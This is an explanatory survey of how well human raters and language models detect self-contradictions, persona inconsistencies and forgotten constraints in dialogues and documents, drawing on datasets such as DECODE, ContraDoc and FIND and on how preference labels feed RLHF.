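# Whether human raters catch contradictions and forgotten constraints deep in dialogues

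## What raters are asked to notice, and how their judgements train a model

In human evaluation of dialogue, people read conversations between a user and an AI system and judge how well the system did. These people are called raters, or "annotators" in many papers. They may be students, crowdworkers or the staff of a data-labelling company, and developers use their judgements both to compare systems and to train them. Some faults, such as a rude or garbled reply, are visible in a single message. Others are visible only when two messages are compared, as when the system contradicts something it said many messages earlier or forgets a rule that the user set at the start. A rater can catch these faults only by remembering the earlier message or scrolling back to it. Few studies have measured directly how often raters catch them.

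### A twelve-turn example

Suppose a company sets up a cooking assistant to play Rosa, a character whose profile describes a retired baker in Porto who has never owned a mobile phone. Each message counts as one turn, so the user writes the odd turns and the assistant writes the even ones.

In turn 1 the user asks for a week of family dinners with no nuts in any recipe, because his daughter has an allergy. The system agrees in turn 2, introduces itself as Rosa, proposes lentil soup for Monday and says she has never eaten meat. In turn 3 the user says he cooks for four and asks about Tuesday, and in turn 4 the system suggests a spinach pasta bake. In turn 5 he asks whether Rosa misses the bakery, and in turn 6 the system writes fondly about getting up at four in the morning. In turn 7 he asks for something quick on Wednesday. The system suggests an omelette in turn 8 and adds that Rosa's own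 midweek favourite was always her sister's roast chicken. In turn 9 the user asks about her weekends, and in turn 10 the system writes that she bakes on Saturdays and photographs every loaf on her phone. In turn 11 the user asks for a Sunday dessert, and in turn 12 the system gives a recipe for pear tart made with flour, butter, sugar, eggs, pears and ground almonds.

Turn 8 is a **self-contradiction**, a statement that cannot be true together with something the same speaker said earlier. Rosa cannot both live without meat and have a favourite chicken dinner. *I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) introduces DECODE, a dataset for this kind of error, in which the task is to decide whether the last message of a dialogue contradicts anything before it. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) introduces ABC-Eval, a scheme in which raters mark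 each system turn yes or no for a list of behaviours, including self-contradiction. It has a separate label for **partner contradiction**, in which the system contradicts or misremembers something the user said earlier. Rosa's conversation has no such error, but it would if turn 12 had described the tart as serving the user's family of three.

Turn 10 contains a **persona inconsistency**, a departure from the character, biography or role that the system has claimed or that its operator gave it. The conflicting fact about the phone is in the profile but not the conversation, so a rater who sees only the transcript cannot catch it. If the system has stated its biography in the conversation, a persona inconsistency is usually a self-contradiction too. Nie and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that says it is a stay-at-home mother and then, when the user asks how many children it has,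 answers that it has none yet.

Turn 12 is a **constraint violation**, a response that breaks an instruction from an earlier turn that is still in force. It is not a contradiction, because an instruction is neither true nor false and the system never claimed that the tart was free of nuts. The mention of chicken in turn 8 concerns Rosa's eating habits, which may remind an attentive rater of what she said about them before. Turn 12 is a good answer to turn 11, and its list of ingredients contains nothing that points back to turn 1, so a rater will see the almonds as an error only with the allergy already in mind.

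*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for language models, includes two kinds of test conversation in which the final response must take account of something the user said earlier. In some, the user states a rule in the first turn and says that it holds throughout. For instance, the organiser of a children's film festival wants no film with a UK age rating of 15 or 18. In others, the user states no rule but mentions a fact that matters later. A man looking for a restaurant in Chicago mentions that his girlfriend has a nut allergy, and later he asks for dessert recipes. By design, the last message in these conversations never asks about the earlier fact directly, so the link between them can be faint. For grading, human experts wrote a **rubric question** for each conversation, a yes/no question that a judge can answer from the final response alone. For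 the desserts, the question is whether any of the recipes contains nuts. The expert who wrote it had already connected the request to the allergy, but a rater with an ordinary transcript has to make that connection unprompted.

Raters must also judge whether a rule is "still in force". If Rosa's user had written in turn 11 that his daughter would be away on Sunday, raters could reasonably disagree about whether the almonds broke his rule. MultiChallenge avoids this problem because its users never give a later instruction that conflicts with their first-turn rule, but real users might.

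**Turn distance** is the number of turns from the earlier statement or instruction to the turn that conflicts with it. The distance is 6 for the roast chicken (turn 2 to turn 8) and 11 for the almonds (turn 1 to turn 12). It is less clear for the phone in turn 10. The distance is 10 if the profile counts as turn 0, but a rater who has the profile open beside the transcript doesn't need to look back over any turns.

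### Detection, false alarms and agreement

To measure how well raters catch errors, a researcher must know independently which turns contain one. The **detection rate** is the share of real errors that a rater reports, and the **false-alarm rate** is the share of error-free turns in which the rater reports an error. Both are needed because a rater who flags every turn would have a perfect detection rate without distinguishing errors from correct turns. If 10 of 100 system turns contain an error and a rater, Ana, flags four of those 10, her detection rate is 40%.

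| | Turn contains an error | Turn is error-free |
|---|---|---|
| Ana reports an error | 3 | 1 |
| Ana reports nothing | 7 | 89 |

Ana's detection rate is 3 out of 10, or 30%. Her false-alarm rate is 1 out of 90, about 1%.

Answer keys are expensive, and most studies of raters instead report **agreement**, which is how often two raters give the same label. Suppose a second rater, Ben, reads the same 100 turns as Ana. He finds the same three errors and raises one false alarm, on a different turn from hers.

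| | Ben reports an error | Ben reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ana reports an error | 3 | 1 |
| Ana reports nothing | 1 | 95 |

Ana and Ben agree on 98 turns out of 100. Much of that agreement is to be expected, because two people who seldom flag anything will agree most of the time whatever they read. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e), where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random but at their usual rate. Ana and Ben each flag 4% of turns, so P_e is 0.04 × 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.96, or about 0.923, and κ is 0.74. Krippendorff's alpha, which can also handle more than two raters and missing labels, makes the same kind of correction using disagreement. It divides how much the raters actually disagreed (D_o) by how much they would disagree if they labelled at random (D_e), then subtracts the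 result from 1, so α = 1 − D_o / D_e. On both scales, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Ana and Ben both missed the same seven of the ten errors, even though their kappa of 0.74 is above 0.67, which Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, mention as the accepted threshold in their field. The bottom right cell of the second table counts those seven errors together with 88 turns that really are clean, so no statistic computed from that table can distinguish the two.

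Another pair, Clara and Dev, each find six of the ten errors and raise no false alarms, but they have only three of those errors in common. They agree on 94 turns, and their kappa is 0.47. By the usual standards their labels are worse than Ana and Ben's, although each of them finds twice as many errors as Ana or Ben and together they find nine of the ten.

Agreement between raters is evidence of reliability, meaning that they apply the instructions consistently, but it cannot establish validity, meaning that they are measuring the right thing. Artstein and Poesio give the example of two witnesses to an event, who may share a prejudice and both be wrong. James (2026) repeats the warning for current practice in *Counting on Consensus* and adds that tight deadlines push raters towards quick, superficial judgements, which can raise agreement for the wrong reasons. If every rater skims the middle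 of a long transcript, they will all agree that nothing is wrong there.

Raw percentages of agreement are even more misleading when errors are rare. Artstein, in a separate chapter, gives the example of a text of over 19,000 words and symbols, of which about 200, or 1%, belong to the phenomenon of interest. Two annotators who marked completely different sets of 200 would still agree on 98% of the text. Consistency errors in dialogue are also rare. In ABC-Eval, raters found self-contradictions, partner contradictions and needless repetitions in about 5% of the responses of four chatbots selected in 2021.

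That 5% includes only the errors that raters reported. Finch and colleagues screened their raters on hand-made training conversations with an answer key. For the consistency labels, they accepted anyone who made mistakes on fewer than three turns of the last training conversation, so a rater could miss two contradictions and still qualify. The 400 real conversations had no answer key. A second rater read 100 of them, which measured how well raters agreed but not what share of the errors they caught. If the raters missed more errors than they wrongly reported, the chatbots contradicted themselves more often than the published rate.

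### From a judgement to a trained model

To give feedback on whole conversations, raters read two transcripts and choose the better one, or they score each transcript and the developer derives the choice from the scores. Each choice becomes a **preference label**, a record that a rater judged one response or conversation better than another. The developer then trains a **reward model** to give higher numerical scores to the texts that raters preferred. The **policy**, the language model that the developer wants to improve, writes new replies. The reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes each stage in detail.

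The link between labels and numbers is usually the **Bradley–Terry formula**, after a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of conversations A and B, and σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The chance that a rater prefers A depends only on how far A's score is above B's. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Fitting works in the other direction, from raters' choices to scores. If 73 raters out of 100 prefer a Rosa conversation with a nut-free crumble to the one with the almond tart, the gap between the two scores that best explains their choices is about 1. In practice the developer minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the labelled pairs, which pushes the preferred text's score up and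 the other one's down. The formula assumes that one hidden score per text lies behind everyone's choices, which Lambert calls a useful approximation.

Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so it matters which two texts the rater compares. Lambert reports that developers normally keep the conversation so far fixed and ask the rater to choose between two candidate replies to the final prompt. In Rosa's case, the rater would compare two versions of turn 12 that follow the same eleven turns. The roast chicken in turn 8 would be part of both histories, so it could not favour either candidate, even if the rater noticed it clearly. The rater's label could reflect only the almonds in turn 12.

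In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) have raters compare two whole conversations instead, because a turn's quality often depends on what comes after it. A chatbot that asks the user for more details may look worse than one that answers at once, until the rater sees how much better the later answer is. Every error in either conversation can then influence the label, but the rater has to read both to the end and keep track of them. For *InterMT*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of conversations that mix text and images. Their raters scored single turns on four criteria and whole conversations on five, including awareness of context, and the dataset holds 32,459 sets of these annotations.

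Training practice varies in recent reports. *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on a mixture of single prompts and multi-turn dialogues. Preference comparisons supply the main reward, and rubric scores add to it where consistency matters, including faithfulness to what the user said earlier. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward model that is also calibrated on human labels, but the conversations in the developers' in-house arena stop at the first user turn. A comparison on one opening message cannot reward or punish anything that depends on an earlier turn.

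A preference label also records much less than the rater knew. As Lambert points out, the label is relative, so the chosen text need only be better than the alternative, not correct. Raters often use a graded scale, from "much better" to "much worse", but developers commonly reduce the rating to a choice of one text over the other before training. A rater may notice the almonds, think less of the conversation for it, and still prefer it to a duller one, which produces the same label as a rater who noticed nothing.

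An error deep in a conversation changes a model only if several steps follow. After the system puts almonds in the tart, the rater must remember turn 1 to notice the mistake, and must then count it rather than forgive it because Rosa is good company. The label must also reflect the mistake, which in a comparison means that the almonds must change which response the rater picks. The reward model then has to learn, from many choices given without reasons, to score responses lower when they forget instructions, and the policy has to learn from those scores.

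## Confirming a contradiction that was planted: the DECODE dataset

Nie and colleagues built DECODE to train and test automatic contradiction detectors. Workers wrote most of its contradictions on purpose, so the researchers knew where those errors were before any rater looked. Other workers then voted on whether each contradiction was really there. Their task was easy because the suspect message was always the last one in the dialogue and they knew what kind of error to look for.

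### How workers wrote and checked the contradictions

Nie and colleagues showed paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk snippets from four existing collections of chat between people. Each worker added one or two messages to a conversation so that the last message contradicted something its speaker had said before, then marked the earlier messages involved in the contradiction. Workers could choose any kind of contradiction. In one published example, a person hopes a friend will stay in touch with some old companions, then two messages later advises the friend to forget about them and move on.

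To qualify, workers had to classify all five dialogues in an entry test correctly, three of which ended in a contradiction. Someone guessing would pass about once in 32 attempts. Each worker could write at most 20 examples, so that the habits of a few prolific writers would not shape the dataset.

The workers produced 17,713 contradicting dialogues. Three other people checked some of them, and Nie and colleagues reserved the 4,121 that all three confirmed for tuning and testing detectors. The other 13,592 became training data. Each part also includes an equal number of ordinary dialogues from the same four collections as error-free examples.

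### Three votes on each contradiction

Nie and colleagues report how many dialogues received three, two, one or no confirmations, but one of the counts is wrong. They give 6,214 unanimous cases, possibly a copying error, since that is also the number of training examples from one of the four source collections. The percentages beside the counts fit 4,121 unanimous cases out of 6,313, and the paper gives 4,121 elsewhere, so the table uses that count. Its last column gives the expected shares if every verifier had the same chance of confirming any dialogue, independently of the other two.

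| Verifiers who confirmed the contradiction | Dialogues | Share | Share expected if verifiers erred independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 4,121 | 65.28% | 52.5% |
| Two | 1,211 | 19.18% | 37.7% |
| One | 497 | 7.87% | 9.0% |
| None | 484 | 7.67% | 0.7% |

The average verifier confirmed (3 × 4,121 + 2 × 1,211 + 497) / (3 × 6,313), or about 80.7%, of the dialogues. If verifiers' errors were independent, all three would confirm 0.807³, or about 53%, of the dialogues and all three would reject 0.193³, or 0.7%, which is about 45 dialogues. In fact, all three rejected 484. The rejections therefore cluster on certain dialogues that few or no verifiers confirmed, while all three confirmed most of the others.

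Some of the rejected dialogues may contain contradictions too subtle for most readers, and in others the writer may have failed to create one. A strict reader could object that the person who hoped for a lasting friendship and then advised forgetting it had simply changed their mind. Language models do fail at similar tasks. *TWIST* (2026), a benchmark for conversational memory, kept only 200 of about 490 test items generated by a model, some of them meant to contradict an earlier turn. In most of the discarded items, the model relied on words from the wrong speaker, treated something the conversation never mentioned as contradicted by it, or merely asked whether someone had changed their mind. The failure rate of DECODE's human writers is unknown.

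A simple model shows how much this affects the detection rate. It has two groups of dialogues, and verifiers decide independently within each group. Fitted to the votes, it puts 84% of the dialogues in a clear group, where each verifier has a 92% chance of confirming the contradiction, and 16% in a doubtful group, where the chance is 22%. Verifiers then detected 92% of the real contradictions if the doubtful dialogues are failed attempts, but only 81% if those dialogues contain real but subtle contradictions. The model has as many unknowns as the table has independent numbers, so its close fit is no evidence that it is true. The table also covers only dialogues that a writer had tried to make contradictory, so it gives no false-alarm rate for ordinary ones.

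Nie and colleagues nevertheless conclude that "humans are able to swiftly identify such contradictions", because at least three people verified every example in the test sets. They contrast people with their detectors, the best of which scored 84.69% on conversations with chatbots and about 81% on a strict version of the main test, in which the detector must also name exactly the right earlier messages. But a contradiction entered the main test set only if all three verifiers confirmed it, so the verifiers' success rate on that set is 100% by construction. If each verifier independently caught only half of the contradictions, all three would still confirm about one in eight, and their success rate on a test set made from those would also be 100%. The test set leaves out the 2,192 dialogues that at least one verifier rejected, even though those dialogues could show how often people fail. Unanimous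 votes also don't show that people identify contradictions quickly.

*Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025), a study of documents rather than dialogues, reaches the opposite conclusion from similar data. The researchers planted contradictions in texts and asked people to check 140 of them. People confirmed 84 of the 100 that involved one document or a pair of documents, close to DECODE's 81%, but only 17 of 40 of a more complicated type called conditional. The researchers took the unconfirmed cases as a sign that their contradictions were subtle enough for people to miss. But some of those cases may not have been contradictions at all, and the same ambiguity applies to DECODE's 484 unanimous rejections.

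### Contradictions that chatbots made

A smaller part of DECODE contains contradictions by real chatbots. Workers talked to a range of bots and marked any message in which the bot contradicted itself. In some conversations, Nie and colleagues told the workers to goad the bot into a contradiction. Three other people then checked the labels. This part has 764 dialogues, half of which end in a contradiction by the bot. Nie and colleagues count 381 contradictions among the 8,933 messages in the full conversations.

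Nobody planted these errors, so the list depends on what the workers noticed while chatting. If a bot gave two different jobs and the worker didn't notice, the message counted as clean. The verifiers also checked the dialogues with a clean ending, so they could have caught an oversight in the last message, but Nie and colleagues describe no such check for the bot's other messages. Since goading increased the number of contradictions and oversights left some out of the count, 381 in 8,933 is a poor estimate of how often these bots contradicted themselves.

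Another experiment gives a rough idea of how often people recognise a chatbot's contradiction when the message is pointed out to them. Three verifiers judged replies by the chatbot BlenderBot that people had already identified as contradictions, as a baseline for a test of re-ranking the bot's replies with the detector. At least two verifiers confirmed 84.2% of these contradictions, all three confirmed 42.1%, and the average verifier confirmed 75%. These percentages fit 76 replies, of which 32 got three votes, 32 got two, 11 got one and 1 got none. Rounded to whole replies, this is the split expected if each verifier independently had a 75% chance of confirming each reply.

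The verifiers' disagreements about these replies therefore look like independent lapses or differences in strictness, unlike the clustered rejections of the written contradictions. This may be because somebody had already judged every reply on the list to be a contradiction, which would remove most of the failed cases. A sample of 76 is too small to rule out some clustering, and it excludes contradictions that nobody had identified.

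### Nine hundred "false" flags

To detect contradictions automatically, Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on DECODE. The version that worked best on chatbot conversations pairs the last message, u_n, with each earlier message u_i by the same speaker. It estimates the probability of a contradiction for each pair and takes the highest:

ŷ = max f(u_i, u_n), over all earlier messages u_i by the same speaker.

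The detector flags the last message if ŷ is above 0.5. It correctly classified 93.19% of the main test set and 84.69% of the human-bot set. Half of the dialogues in each set end in a contradiction.

Contradictions are much rarer in whole conversations, so Nie and colleagues also ran the detector on every bot message in the 764 dialogues. It found 74.28% of the listed contradictions (its recall), or about 283 of 381. Only 23.94% of its flags matched a listed contradiction (its precision). It raised about 1,180 flags in all, so roughly 900 fell on messages with no listed contradiction.

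Nobody appears to have published a check of how many of those 900 were contradictions that people had missed, but there is reason to suspect that some were. The list of 381 seems to contain only messages that all three verifiers had confirmed, because the detector's recall equals the rate at which it flagged such messages, 74.3%. The detector also flagged 44.3% of the messages that one verifier had called a contradiction and 46.3% of those that two had, so some of the "false" flags probably fell on messages that people disagreed about.

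The detector also flagged 22.9% of all bot messages but only 5.5% of the messages that people wrote in the same conversations. The bots may have contradicted themselves much more often than the workers noticed, or something in their style, such as repeating themselves in slightly different words, may have misled the detector.

If a tenth of the 900 flags were right, there would be at least 471 real contradictions, and the human list would cover at most 81% of them. If a quarter were right, the list would cover at most 63%, and the detector's precision would be about 43% instead of 24%. Nie and colleagues have put the dataset online, so new raters could check this by judging a mixture of flagged and unflagged messages without knowing which were which.

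Researchers have also treated human labels as the answer key in later work. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (2023) tests automatic detection on 1,634 of ABC-Eval's chatbot responses. A detector would lose points for finding a contradiction that the raters had missed.

Missed errors may do less harm when the aim is only to rank chatbots. Across the bots in DECODE, the detector's average score correlated at 0.81 with the rate of contradictions people identified. If people overlook the same share of contradictions in every bot, each bot's measured rate is too low but the ranking is right. The ranking could be wrong if some bots' contradictions are harder to notice, for example because those bots write more fluently.

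### Two extra turns

Nie and colleagues also made a version of the test with 2,079 longer dialogues, inserting a randomly chosen pair of messages between the original statement and the message that contradicts it. Only models took this test, so it provides no evidence about people.

The pairwise detector flagged 91.5% of the longer dialogues and had an accuracy of 93.2% on the main test. A rival version, which reads the whole history as one text, scored 97.5% on the longer dialogues and 96.8% on the main test. The longer dialogues are a weak test of both designs, so these scores are not good evidence that two more turns make little difference.

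The pairwise detector scores pairs of messages by the same speaker separately and takes the maximum, so two conflicting messages get the same score however far apart they are. Inserting another message by that speaker adds a pair, which can raise the maximum but not lower it. The drop from 93.2% to 91.5% must therefore come from the change in the test, since half of the main test consists of clean dialogues and the longer version has none.

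When Nie and colleagues deleted the earlier messages that the last one contradicted, the whole-history detector recognised only 34.4% of the resulting dialogues as free of contradictions, compared with 78.4% for the pairwise detector. The whole-history detector had apparently learned what a deliberately contradictory message sounds like, without comparing it with earlier messages. Human verifiers may have used similar cues, because a line written to contradict a conversation can sound odd by itself. If they did, their 80.7% would overstate how well people recognise accidental contradictions.

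### Contradictions from newer models

In *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems*, Sato, Akama and colleagues (2024) collected contradictions from language models instead of human writers. They chose 4,350 points in chats between acquaintances where one person asks a follow-up question about something the other has said, and had eight models write the answer. In one chat, a speaker says she hurt her toe doing ballet, and the other person asks whether she practises often. One model, answering for her, wrote that she doesn't do ballet and had only been watching a performance.

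Three workers judged whether each response contradicted one earlier statement, which Sato and colleagues had picked out for them. A response counted as contradictory if at least two workers saw a contradiction and as consistent if none did, which gave 10,503 contradictory and 17,271 consistent responses. Eight responses to each of 4,350 questions make 34,800, so about 7,000, or a fifth, must have received exactly one vote for contradiction and been left out. Some of those votes were probably false alarms, and others may have come from the only worker who noticed a real contradiction.

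Agreement among the workers was modest. Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, was 0.405 when the earlier statement came two messages before the response, 0.465 at four messages and 0.408 at six. Agreement did not decline with distance, but the workers did not have to find the earlier statement themselves. Sato and colleagues stopped at six messages because the cost of annotation rises steeply with distance.

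Sato and colleagues also compared agreement among their workers with agreement among DECODE's. When at least one worker saw a contradiction, the other two agreed in 30.4% of cases for the models' responses and, by their calculation, 78.4% for DECODE. The DECODE figure is based on the misprinted 6,214. The corrected count gives 70.7%, which is still much higher than 30.4%. They suggest that models write more ambiguous sentences than people do. For instance, one model claimed that an interview had gone well because "they called me back to set up an interview", which is a contradiction only if both phrases refer to the same interview.

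False alarms may also explain part of the gap. Everyone who wrote a DECODE contradiction was trying to create one, whereas about half of the models' responses received no votes, so there were far more sound responses that could draw a stray vote. In a pilot study, Sato and colleagues had ten workers judge each of 700 responses at a distance of two messages. At least one worker saw a contradiction in 238 of the responses, at least two in 101, and at least four in 23. If each worker wrongly flagged 4% of clean responses, about a third of the responses would get at least one vote, as happened in the pilot. But only about 6% would get two or more, compared with 14% in the pilot, so many of the flagged responses probably contained something that looked like a contradiction to several people.

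Contradictions produced by models also differ in kind from those people wrote for DECODE. Among 200 contradictions from DECODE, Sato and colleagues found none in which a single message contradicted itself, but for seven of the eight models at least 4 in 50 did. A detector trained on DECODE scored 95.2% on DECODE's own written test but 54% to 66% on the eight models' responses. Part of that drop comes from how Sato and colleagues selected the responses. They sampled 100 candidates for each one and kept a candidate that a DECODE-style detector rated among the most contradictory, so even the consistent responses tend to fool such detectors. On DECODE's human-bot conversations, which were not filtered this way, a detector trained on all of DECODE scored 82.9% and one trained on the new collection scored 78.7%.

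### Other collections, and labels from models

*CDCONV* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) used automatic methods, such as paraphrasing an earlier question, to provoke Chinese chatbots into contradicting themselves. In one conversation the bot says it is in Beijing and, when asked again, in Shanghai. The dataset has 11,660 conversations of only four messages each, and 4,351 of them contain a contradiction. Two annotators judged every conversation, and a third helped settle disagreements. The published measure of quality is a 95% pass rate in the researchers' spot checks, which compared the final labels with the researchers' own judgement. It doesn't show how often two annotators agreed before discussion.

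Zheng and colleagues chose this method because contradictions were rare in natural conversations. They read 200 chats with about 30 exchanges each and found roughly one contradiction per chat. That count, like the marks in DECODE's human-bot set, includes only contradictions that somebody noticed.

The planted contradictions in other collections are just as close to the end of the dialogue. *Inconsistent dialogue responses and how to recover from them* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes CIDER, a set of 27,180 Chinese dialogues. The researchers told annotators to contradict a particular message from one of the last two turns and discouraged simple negation. After "I went to the supermarket yesterday", for instance, an annotator should write that they had been at home for four days. This conflict is less obvious because a reader has to work out that staying at home rules out the trip.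 For quality control, the annotation company ran checks and the researchers spot-checked 10% of the items.

For *Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write more than 6,000 contradictory dialogues averaging four sentences. Two people assessed the quality of the contradictions in 200 of them, with a kappa of 0.76. Their agreement was much higher than in the Sato collection, but contradictions are easy to find in dialogues this short.

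More recently, researchers have begun using language models as labellers. For *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (2026), a GPT model read each conversation, chose its main fault from a fixed list that includes contradiction, and cited the turns involved. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini counted the logical contradictions in simulated conversations. *Towards Automated Error Discovery* (2025) still uses human labels for self-contradictions and partner contradictions, but these come from older datasets, and one test split contains only one partner contradiction. A model can read a long transcript without getting tired, but if its labels serve as the answer key, any contradiction it misses will be treated as consistent dialogue, as in DECODE's human-bot set.

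## Finding a contradiction that nobody has pointed out

The people who checked DECODE's contradictions knew which message to suspect, but a rater with a full transcript usually doesn't. The rater has to compare each statement with all the earlier ones or happen to remember the one it contradicts. This is **unaided search**, looking for an error in a whole text with no passage highlighted. Most measurements of it come from documents and stories, which have a single narrator and no turns, though one pair of experiments used chats between people. In the tests on whole documents and stories, people generally found fewer than half of the planted errors.

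### One reader, one document, no hint

In *CONTRADOC*, Li, Raheja and Kumar (2023) planted contradictions in news articles, stories and Wikipedia pages of 100 to 2,200 tokens (up to about 1,600 words). GPT-4 chose a statement in each document and wrote a sentence that contradicted it. For example, if an article says that all its kidney donors are between 20 and 45, the new sentence might mention a donor aged 70. The researchers either added the new sentence or replaced the original with it, and kept versions that still read smoothly by automatic measures.

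Two annotators then saw both conflicting sentences highlighted and judged whether the contradiction was real. Li and colleagues reviewed the disputed cases themselves. The remaining contradictions were therefore ones that people recognised when shown where to look.

For the human test, Li and colleagues gave 150 of the documents, half of which contained a contradiction, to a different group of readers, one per document. Readers had to say whether the document contradicted itself and, if so, quote the evidence. The published rates are shares of all 150 documents, so the "true positive" rate of 18.0% means 27 documents, or 36% of the 75 that contained a contradiction. The table converts the other rates in the same way.

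| | 75 documents with a contradiction | 75 clean documents |
|---|---|---|
| Reader reported a contradiction and quoted the altered sentence | 20 | – |
| Reader reported a contradiction but quoted something else | 7 | 10 |
| Reader reported no contradiction | 48 | 65 |

Readers located 20 of the 75 contradictions (26.7%) and raised false alarms on 10 of the 75 clean documents (13.3%). The seven documents in the middle row are probably false alarms too. They make up 12.7% of the 55 documents where readers failed to locate the contradiction, which is almost the same as the false alarm rate on clean documents. The 26.7% is therefore a better estimate of the detection rate than the 36%, though the true figure lies between the two if some of those seven readers saw the real conflict but quoted only the other half of it. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval around 26.7% runs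 from about 18% to 38%.

The contrast with the highlighted sentences is large, but it overstates the effect of highlighting because every contradiction had already passed a human check, as in DECODE's test set. The DECODE verifiers' average of about 81% before any selection is a fairer comparison, although their dialogues were short.

On the same test, GPT-4 flagged 30 of the 75 contradictory documents, quoted the right passage in 26 (34.7%) and wrongly flagged seven documents that had no contradiction. Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 outperformed people, but chance would often produce a lead of six documents out of 75.

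On the full dataset, GPT-4's success depended heavily on how it was asked. It flagged 8% of the contradictory documents when asked only for a yes or no, and located 36% of the contradictions when also asked for evidence. When told that the document contained a contradiction and asked for the five most suspicious sentences, it included the altered one 70% of the time. When given one of the two conflicting sentences, it found the other in 77% of cases. Li and colleagues tested people only on the version that asked for a yes or no with evidence, so the study cannot show how much a hint would have helped them.

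### What models find and what authors overlook

GPT-4's 34.7% is now out of date. In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on ContraDoc. They deleted the sentences that a model had already flagged, asked it to search again, and had it filter the combined list. This helped the models identify the conflicting sentences. They did not repeat the human test.

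*On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2025) presents a harder test called FIND, a set of 500 company filings, bond disclosures, economic reports and non-fiction books. Financial experts edited an inconsistency into each document. In one example, the text gives a town's free cash as $32,813,163 and the table beside it gives $38,813,163. The median document has 35,000 tokens, about 16 times the length of the longest in ContraDoc. A model has to list every inconsistency it can find, and it scores if the planted one is on the list.

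The best model in the original test, GPT-5, found 64% of the planted inconsistencies. *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026), an update from the researchers' employer, Kensho, reports that GPT-5.5 found 76%, with 92% on short labour-market reports and 60% on bond disclosures. These scores are not directly comparable with the ContraDoc results, because a model can list several guesses per document. Experts judged only about half of GPT-5's additional suggestions on the FIND documents to be real inconsistencies. Even so, current models find most planted inconsistencies in texts far longer than those in which ContraDoc's readers found about a quarter.

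FIND has no human baseline, and a fair one would take a lot of expert time. Experts told Lovering and colleagues that checking just the tables in a comparable financial document takes four hours on average. The best evidence about people is indirect. GPT-5 also read 50 research papers, and two of the researchers judged 136 of its 196 suggestions to be real inconsistencies that the papers' own authors had missed, nearly three per paper. None changed a paper's conclusions, and some of the papers were unfinished drafts. These figures don't give a human detection rate because nobody knows how many inconsistencies the authors had already corrected.

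People also catch errors that models miss. Lovering and colleagues collected 45 financial reports in which analysts had found inconsistencies, mostly in long tables of numbers. The best models found no more than 11% of these inconsistencies. GPT-5 found the known error in 12 of 25 research papers whose authors had corrected an inconsistency in a later version. A list of errors compiled only by people or only by models is therefore likely to be incomplete.

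Lovering and colleagues write that inconsistencies are often "hard to find but easy to verify", but their own graders had some trouble verifying them. Financial experts sorted GPT-5's suggestions into real, not real and unsure, and two experts chose the same category for only 58.8% of them, with a kappa of 0.31. For the research papers, agreement was 67.8% and kappa 0.38. The graders settled disagreements by discussion. Many of the suggestions depended on technical details, so checking them was harder than confirming that a 70-year-old is not between 20 and 45.

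### Plot holes and financial errors

A few newer studies include a human test. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja, 2025) tested people and models on plot holes, which are inconsistencies in a story's events or facts. For example, Dr Watson's war wound is in different places in different Sherlock Holmes stories.

The researchers created plot holes in short stories by having a language model pick a fact from the opening, such as a character's nationality, and rewrite the story as if that fact were false. They then joined the original opening to the rewritten remainder. At least three people checked each proposed plot hole after being given an explanation of it, and a majority accepted about 70% of them. The final set has 207 flawed stories and 207 unaltered ones, averaging 731 words.

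Nine undergraduate English majors then read 50 of the stories without hints, with three people judging each story. They were right about whether a story had a plot hole 76% of the time, and 68% when they also had to mark the conflicting sentences. These scores combine flawed and clean stories, so a reader who always reported no error would score 50% on an even mixture. If half of the 50 stories were flawed, the share of plot holes that readers located equals 36% plus their false-alarm rate on clean stories, or 49% if they raised false alarms as often as ContraDoc's readers. On the same combined scale, ContraDoc's readers scored 61% and 57%.

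The English majors may have done better because they were trained readers, the stories were short, or the plot holes were more prominent. Sclar and colleagues report that people usually erred by overlooking a detail, whereas models more often misread a character's motives or invented an inconsistency. They also assembled a set of longer stories but did not test people on it.

In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026), two second-year finance students checked 100 Chinese financial documents, each with several planted errors. The students found 44% of the reasoning errors, a category that includes contradictory clauses, inconsistent figures and wrong totals. About 85% of the errors they reported in this category were real. GPT-4o found 57% of the reasoning errors, but only 28% of its reports were correct.

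The students also missed errors that were visible in a single line. They caught only 61% of general errors, such as a date of April 31 or a missing number, so some of the contradictions they missed must have come from ordinary lapses of attention rather than the difficulty of connecting two distant passages. With only two students, the exact percentages are unreliable.

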